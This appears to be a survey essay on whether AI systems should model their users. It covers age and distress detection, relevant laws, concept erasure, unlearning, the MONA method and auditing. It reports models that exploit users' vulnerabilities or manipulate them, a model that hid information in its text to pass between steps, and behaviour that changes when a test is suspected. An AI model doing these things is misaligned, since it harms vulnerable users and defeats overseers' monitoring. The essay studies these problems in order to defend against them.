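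Garrabrant replied that it also matters what the trainers comment on. People who check only whether a physics answer is correct reveal little about themselves. If they also judge how the system reached the answer, their comments reveal much about how people think and what they find acceptable. Shah accepted this point, which he hadn't appreciated before. He guessed that judging the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, though he admitted he had made the number up. For a marketing system, he thought the increase might be one per cent.

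Shah still thought the oversight was probably worth the drawbacks. Someone who sees only correct answers can't tell whether the system is reaching them in a way that will be dangerous later. If he is right, keeping a system ignorant of people means giving up one of the better ways to make it safe.

Garrabrant's reasons had changed since 2019, and he now thought the strongest reason to avoid human models was that a system without them would be easier to inspect. He suggested that with 20 years of hard work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He had no hope that they could distinguish a system modelling people to manipulate them from one modelling people for a legitimate purpose. Shah was much more optimistic about this.

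This affects the middle position more than either extreme. A limited instructor model is useful only if someone can verify that the system uses what it knows about the instructor to interpret her request. Kumar and Garrabrant had described human modelling as something to do very well or not at all, and advised designers to choose early. Shah saw it as a matter of degree. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, but he wouldn't have put resources into systems without human models. Garrabrant wasn't sure which approach was riskier, and wanted researchers to pursue both because their risks were of different kinds.

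### The cost of leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant discuss several difficulties with their own proposal. A transit system is for people, so the task of designing one is hard to specify without describing them. A system can also learn something about whoever set a puzzle from the puzzle itself. A precisely specified objective usually leaves out something people care about, and nobody knows how to turn a vague request into a precise specification automatically without modelling the person who made it. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many kinds of work. Finally, it isn't obvious how to make the future better with a system that can prove theorems or build materials atom by atom but contains no information about human values.

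In the transit example, a system that knew how people travel might well produce more good designs than one that didn't, and 86 per cent might be achievable. The system has to know how far passengers will walk to a station, but not which arguments will win over the officials who judge the plan. These two kinds of knowledge are separable in principle, but in practice the system might learn both from the same text.

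Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that a system trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Companies have since built their assistants from language models, which learn from human text, so it is too late for these assistants to avoid human models altogether. Avoiding them is more realistic for specialised scientific systems. Shah's example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and doesn't need to know anything about the biologist who asks.

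### Care and exploitation need the same facts

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to lose five kilos before a party next Saturday. If she is 13, she should get a different answer from an adult. An assistant that knows her age can protect her, but a company selling diet pills could use the same knowledge to target her. Signs that someone is in despair or has come to depend on a chatbot for company can also be used to protect or target them.

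But the two uses don't always need equally detailed knowledge. In the earlier example of raters, flattery raised a system's reward only if the person was more likely than not to be vulnerable, because it annoyed everyone else. Many protective actions do little harm when they turn out to be unnecessary. If seeing a helpline number helps someone in crisis 99 times as much as it bothers someone who isn't, the assistant should show it whenever the chance of a crisis is above one per cent, and a rough guess is often enough to judge that.

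A system could also avoid guessing by treating everyone with the same care. For example, it could include a helpline number in every conversation without modelling anyone. But banning romantic role-play for everyone would restrict adults in order to protect children, and a company that didn't want to restrict adults would have to find out which users were children. The more a protective measure burdens people who don't need it, the stronger the case for identifying those who do.

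Rough knowledge can still be unsafe. A seller who wants to reach all teenagers needs only a label identifying them, not an understanding of any of them. Withholding the label doesn't guarantee protection either, because the larger chatbots that Eshuijs and colleagues trained could exploit a vulnerability they had inferred from someone's tone.

### What developers do about age and distress

OpenAI began introducing age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer accounts in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the age the user gave, how long the account has existed and the times of day when it is active. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user discusses as a signal.

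If ChatGPT predicts that a user is under 18, it reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role-play, dangerous viral challenges and unhealthy dieting advice. It also shows the user no adverts. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for how the model itself should treat users aged 13 to 17.

When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the safer settings. An adult mistakenly placed in the teenage version can verify her age with a selfie or an identity document, and OpenAI then stops predicting her age. She has to reveal more about herself to correct the guess, but she reveals it to a verification company that passes on only information about her age.

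Distress is much rarer than youth, so it is harder to detect reliably. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that these estimates might change considerably as its methods improve.

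Out of 100,000 users, 150 would be in the suicidal group. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one per cent of everyone else. It would flag 135 people who were at risk and about 1,000 who weren't, so only 12 per cent of its flags would be correct. That is accurate enough to justify showing a flagged user a helpline number, but not calling the user's mother.

OpenAI's procedures reflect this difference. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate someone for the company to alert. If automated monitoring detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour, before any alert goes out. If one does, the contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying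 way but sees no part of the chat.

ChatGPT can also carry information about risk from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a separate model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, when earlier conversations contain serious warning signs. The content of these notes is well outside the limit described earlier for a limited instructor model, but OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns and doesn't use them for personalisation.

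In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, the updates improved the rate of safe responses by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of possible harm to others. The company didn't publish the rates themselves. It gave the notes an average accuracy score of 4.34 out of 5, which suggests that some contained mistakes. A mistaken note about a user's state of mind could make ChatGPT overcautious with them in a later conversation without their knowing why.

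Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use its chatbot app, Claude.ai. In a late 2025 post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic said that it disables accounts confirmed to belong to minors, and that it was developing a classifier to detect subtler signs of youth than a stated age. Another classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but it only triggers a banner with details of crisis services, so false alarms do little harm. The banner can also appear when the conversation is about fiction on these themes, or when the user is worried about someone else.

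Detecting distress doesn't ensure a good response to it. In simulated multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of scenarios, compared with 56 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. Even clinicians don't always agree on what is appropriate. Experts whom OpenAI asked to rate responses to people in distress agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

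### Where laws draw the line

A law can forbid a system from representing something about a person, forbid certain uses of what it represents, or require it to find out something about the person. Recent laws in the European Union, California and China combine these rules in different ways.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A system may still represent the vulnerability, as long as it doesn't exploit it in this way. The ban covers harmful effects as well as intentions, so a regulator needn't prove that anyone meant to exploit people. The threshold for harm is high, however. The chatbot that steered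 an airline customer towards a voucher instead of a refund took advantage of her shortage of money, but losing $270 may not count as significant harm. The ban also doesn't cover loneliness or gullibility unless they result from one of the listed causes.

The same article bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This comes closest to forbidding a representation, because the law prohibits the inference itself, whatever the employer or school does with it. However, in its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interpreted the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. The ban would not cover an office assistant that inferred from the wording of an email that its user dreaded a colleague's questions.

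California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots and excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, so in practice the chatbot has to detect when a user expresses them. Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm also includes detection and referral, though it doesn't mention any law.

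Under SB 243, by contrast, the extra protections for minors, such as a break reminder at least every three hours, apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor. The law therefore doesn't require operators to work out anyone's age, and may give them a reason not to try. A company that predicts ages could have to argue in court about whether a prediction counts as knowledge.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 went much further than the American law in requiring companies to model their users. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. They would also have to identify suspected minors, switch them to a special mode and offer a way to appeal. At the same time, the draft prohibited providers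 from manipulating users' emotions or making psychological control or addiction a design goal.

| Rule | Forbids a representation? | Forbids a use? | Requires detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, exploiting vulnerabilities** | No | Yes, if significant harm is likely | No |
| **EU, emotions at work and in education** | Nearly, for inferences from biometric data | Yes, using a system to make the inference | No |
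| **California, SB 243** | No | Yes, some harmful content | Yes for suicidal thoughts, no for age |
| **China, December 2025 draft** | No | Yes, emotional manipulation | Yes, for emotions, dependence and age |

The draft Chinese rules would require a provider to collect the same information that would help it keep a lonely user talking, and regulators would have to trust it to use that information only to protect her. If Garrabrant is right that nobody will be able to tell from a system's internal workings whether it is modelling people for a legitimate purpose, an inspector would have to look at what happened to the users, as the EU's ban on exploitation allows. By then, some of them might already have been harmed.

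## Ways to keep a system to the task, and how each can fail

Inspectors would have less to look for if a system couldn't easily use information about a person for anything except the task. A designer could withhold the information from the part of the system that acts, erase it from the model's activations, stop rewarding its use, or have the system ask the instructor what she means. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from image classifiers, coding tools and small simulations, not from assistants that serve the public.

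### Withholding the person

A designer can split an assistant into two parts. The first reads the instructor's message and writes a specification of the task, and the second receives only the specification. If the instructor says she can't face more questions from Martin, the specification might be "Send the board the current budget before Thursday, with a note explaining the travel figures", with no mention of her dread.

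Some robots already work like this. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), a survey of language in robotics, describes a system that translates an instruction and a view of the scene into a formal list of objects, a starting state and a goal for a planning program to work from. *ScopeAct* (2026) divides the work similarly on mobile phones. One model turns the instruction into subgoals, and a second chooses actions on the screen and hands control back if it gets stuck.

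In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) call the first step "intent compilation" and divide its output into four contracts. They illustrate these with the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting."

| Contract | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic** | What the request means | Which traveller and trip, and arrival before the new meeting time |
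| **Evidentiary** | Which information counts | The current booking and travel policy, and flight listings less than 15 minutes old |
| **Procedural** | How to do the work | Check the policy, search for flights and hold a fare if allowed |
| **Institutional** | What the system may do alone | Only domestic trips in the same cabin, for at most $200 extra |

The system may take an action a without asking if

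P(all four contracts permit a) ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) measures how serious the action is and α is a threshold that rises with seriousness. In the case of the swapped folders, the assistant was about 97 per cent sure that the instructor wanted the old backup deleted. That would be enough if the threshold were 95 per cent for a deletion it could undo, but not if it were 99 per cent for a permanent one.

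The contracts need not mention anyone's mood or weaknesses, but the first part of the system still has to interpret the message. To turn "Delete folder A" into "Delete the old backup", it must consider whether the instructor has heard about the swap. If it gets this wrong, the second part can't correct the error, because it never receives her original message. Armesto and Kolb accept that compiling an instruction moves the ambiguity without removing it. They see the benefit as letting someone inspect the gaps that remain. Their paper reports no experiment. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design on ambiguous requests. The contracts did not reduce unauthorised actions, because the model writing them had already chosen the wrong objects.

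A specification can also be too weak. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, yet a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. Even a correct specification doesn't guarantee correct work. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) points out that an agent can understand the required order of steps and still carry them out wrongly.

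The specification may still reveal the person. If the first part passes on her own sentences, her style can be enough to identify her. In 2012, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues identified who had written anonymous blog posts, out of 100,000 candidates, in more than a fifth of cases. Short fixed fields would remove most of her style, but the content can still reveal a great deal about her, as in a request to arrange lifts to a child's chemotherapy.

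### Erasing the representation

Another approach leaves the message alone and edits the activations. The best-known method, which *LEACE* (2023) introduces, is least-squares concept erasure. Suppose researchers want to erase whether a user is lonely. They collect activations for users they know to be lonely or not, and average each group. A linear classifier bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activations. By the usual measures of error, no such classifier can beat a constant guess if the two averages are equal, and some classifier can if they differ. LEACE makes them equal with the smallest possible edit:

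r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a set of activations and μ is their average over all users. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part along the direction that separates lonely users from the rest, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts that part from x and leaves everything else unchanged.

The researchers tested LEACE on activations that BERT, a language model, produced from short biographies. A classifier used these activations to predict each person's profession, and its success rate for a given profession differed between men and women. Erasing gender from the activations cut the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. But when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

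This can happen because LEACE equalises the averages for men and women overall, but not among nurses or among surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit for the simplest case, where the task and the trait each have two values and are associated. Any edit that equalises the averages for the two trait values, both overall and within each task group, also destroys the linear information about the task. In the paper's medical example, the task was to detect a collapsed lung on an X-ray and the trait was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, a classifier looking for tubes did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but tubes could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis.

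An assistant would face this difficulty if lonely users made some requests more often than other users did. Suppose 60 per cent of lonely users ask for help with letters, compared with 20 per cent of other users. Ranking users by this request alone would place a random lonely user above a random other user 70 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. An inspector whose probe scored 65 per cent couldn't conclude from this that the activations reveal nothing more than the request does, because the probe might still distinguish lonely users from others among those asking for help with letters.

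*LEACE* left open whether a network could get around the erasure during further training by storing the trait nonlinearly. For example, suppose one activation is 2 or −2 equally often for lonely users, and 1 or −1 equally often for everyone else. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe trained in the usual way can't use the activation to tell them apart. Squaring it gives 4 for lonely users and 1 for everyone else, which separates the groups.

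Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found this kind of encoding in an image model that they kept training with LEACE applied at one layer. At that layer, linear probes were close to chance at identifying a picture's background, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98 out of 1. Linear probes could read the background again within the next two layers.

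Refitting the eraser during training only partly solves this problem, because it catches information that has moved to a new direction but not information that has become nonlinear. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) explains that a network can move private information into directions that a fixed eraser doesn't cover, and recommends refitting every few rounds. Stronger erasers have drawbacks. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) can hide a trait from nonlinear classifiers, but to hide it more thoroughly, it must keep fewer dimensions of the activations. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) trained image networks on pictures from which they had erased information about what each picture showed. LEACE slowed learning in every type of network. A stronger version, which also equalised how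 the pixels varied together, sometimes backfired. It edited each class of picture differently, and some networks learned to recognise the edits and did better than on the original pictures.

Erasing one feature may also damage another. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a tiny network in which two features pointed in opposite directions along one axis. Removing one with LEACE roughly doubled the error on the other. Given what Holmov and colleagues found, erasing a chatbot's general impression of an instructor might also remove the information about whether she trusts its figures. Samanta and colleagues also trained networks to stop outputting a feature without changing how they encoded it. Restoring a single number in the output layer partly recovered the feature, so its absence from the output is poor evidence that the network has lost the information.

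Retraining can also undo unlearning, which adjusts a model's weights until it stops giving certain answers. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced a model's score on the targeted material from 78.9 to 0, and retraining brought it back to 78.2. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased knowledge can return even when the new training data are unrelated to it. Newer methods hold up better to retraining. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model retrained for 1,000 steps on two of five forgotten topics answered only nine of 60 questions about the other three. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), retraining almost completely reversed the effect of an older method but much less of the effect of a newer one.

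None of these experiments tested ways to stop a chatbot from inferring things about its user. This may be harder than making it forget a fact, because the chatbot can infer afresh in each conversation that a user is lonely, without having memorised it. The inference draws on general knowledge of how people write, and the chatbot needs much of that knowledge to understand instructions.

### Changing the reward

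A developer can try to make information about the instructor useless to the model instead of removing it. Rewarding only results that a program can check usually achieves this, but someone has to decide what the program checks. If the model proposes the tests and the instructor approves them, rewarding the model for her approval again gives it an incentive to predict what she will approve.

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) for tasks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. If an assistant makes the instructor slightly more dependent on it each day and her ratings rise a month later, training reinforces what it did at the start. Under MONA, the credit for step t is only

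rₜ + Aₜ

where rₜ is the immediate reward and Aₜ is an overseer's approval of the step, given without seeing what it leads to. The overseer can look ahead and approve a step because it seems likely to help later. But the assistant gets no credit for later benefits that the overseer didn't expect, including those it gains by gradually changing the instructor.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In one, a language model processed loan applications in two steps. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, it learned to hide information in the text from the first step for use in the second, although it wasn't supposed to use that information. An assistant whose first part writes a specification could go wrong in the same way. If a developer trains both parts on the instructor's final rating, the first might learn to signal her mood to the second through the length or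 order of the specification. Rewarding the first part only for the overseer's approval of the specification would remove that incentive.

MONA doesn't prevent manipulation within a single step. If the overseer is also the instructor and flattery sways her, she will immediately approve a flattering answer. The method also limits the assistant to plans whose value the overseer can recognise in advance, so the assistant may miss good ones.

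Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed in 2022, deal with influence inside a step. The developer marks some part of the world as delicate, such as the instructor's state of mind, and gives the system no credit for effects that pass through it. In place of the actual reward, the system maximises

E[U(d, X(d₀))]

where U is the reward, d is the output it chooses, and X(d₀) is the state of mind that a neutral default output d₀ would have left her in. In the earlier example, a vulnerable rater gave a flattering answer 1.0 and a straight one 0.3. Suppose the straight answer is the default, and that she would have given the flattering answer only 0.1 if it had left her as clear-headed as the straight one. Training then compares 0.3 with 0.1, and the straight answer wins. The system no longer has a reason to find out who is vulnerable.

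Nobody can observe the 0.1, so the developer has to estimate it from a causal model of how flattery affects her. The training process therefore needs the kind of knowledge that the assistant is supposed to do without. Many good answers also work by changing what someone believes. If she asks why the travel figures went up, an objective that ignores every change in her beliefs does not reward a clear explanation. The developer would have to count changes in her beliefs about the figures while ignoring changes in her opinion of the assistant, and may be unable to separate the two using her ratings. A system with no incentive to influence her may also still do so by accident.

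### Asking

When an assistant isn't sure what the instructor believes, it can ask. Suppose the likelier reading of her instruction is right with probability p, and that acting on it gains G if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. If a question costs c and always gets a true answer, asking is worthwhile when

c < (1 − p)(G + L)

For the swapped folders, p is about 0.97. If G is 1 and L is 10, a question is worth up to 0.33, a third of the value of doing the job. If the assistant could easily restore the wrong folder, making L only 1, a question would be worth at most 0.06. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring the burden on people in seconds of attention per authorised action.

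The formula assumes that the question will reveal what she wants. "Do you want me to delete folder A?" wouldn't reveal it, because she would say yes whether or not she knew about the swap. "Folder A now holds the current backup. Shall I delete that one or the old one?" would show which backup she wants deleted. To see that the first question is useless, the assistant has to consider that she may be wrong about what is in the folder.

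A system can sometimes find a good question without modelling anyone's beliefs. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which asks a language model for several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, some candidates may keep duplicates and others drop them. TiCoder shows the user an example with duplicates, asks whether the output is right, and discards candidates that conflict with the answer. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The same method would work for the folders if the assistant compared the results of the two readings, because it would then ask which backup to delete rather than ask about the folder's name.

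TiCoder relies on users recognising the right output. Programmers often can, but a newcomer who is asked "Should I merge or rebase?" may simply pick one. To put the question in terms she understands, the assistant needs some idea of what she knows about the task, which a limited instructor model contains. Questions can also influence people, as when one of Williams and colleagues' chatbots used questions to talk users out of a booking.

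### An audit that varies the person

Whichever method a developer chooses, an auditor can check whether information about the person still affects the work. The auditor gives the system the same task many times, changes only who appears to be asking, and counts the differences that the task doesn't justify. If an assistant writes specifications, the auditor can compare them before looking at the finished work.

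The auditor should decide beforehand which differences are acceptable. When a tenant and a lawyer ask for a summary of the same lease, the tenant may reasonably get simpler language, but the assistant shouldn't include the break clause in one summary and omit it from the other. People who grade the answers shouldn't know who appeared to be asking. Because a language model can give different answers to the same message, the auditor also needs a baseline for that variation.

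| Pair of conversations | What can make the answers differ |
|---|---|
| **The same message twice** | Randomness |
| **The same person, with the message reworded** | Randomness and wording |
| **Different people with the same task** | Randomness, wording and the person |

The excess of the third row over the second estimates the effect of the person. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real excess at the usual five per cent significance level, the auditor needs about

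n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

pairs of each kind, where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of unjustified differences in the two rows. If the graders find such differences in 12 per cent of reworded pairs and 15 per cent of pairs with different people, n is about 2,000. If the second figure is 22 per cent, about 220 are enough. The formula treats the pairs as independent, so an auditor who reuses the same 20 tasks needs more.

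Testing many identities separately can also produce false positives. With 280 identities, as in Zhong and colleagues' study of user awareness, about 14 would appear to matter at the five per cent level even if none did. The auditor should retest any that appear to matter with new samples before concluding anything. Averages can hide real effects, because opposite effects on different people can cancel out.

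An audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that the system ignores the person. If 300 pairs contain no unjustified differences, the true rate could still be as high as one per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Rare targets are even easier to miss. If two per cent of users are vulnerable and the auditor models 50 identities on randomly chosen users, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of the identities is vulnerable. The auditor would need 149 identities to bring that chance below five per cent.

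He and colleagues similarly point out that when a classifier looking for a hidden trait scores no better than chance, this may mean only that this classifier failed to find it. An audit can also detect only the effects that its cues and tasks bring out. It may miss behaviour that appears after weeks of conversation, or that the model avoids when a conversation looks like a test. The auditor may also vary the wrong trait. For instance, an audit that varied only loneliness would have missed how the open models in Jiang and colleagues' sales experiment exploited customers who were short of money.
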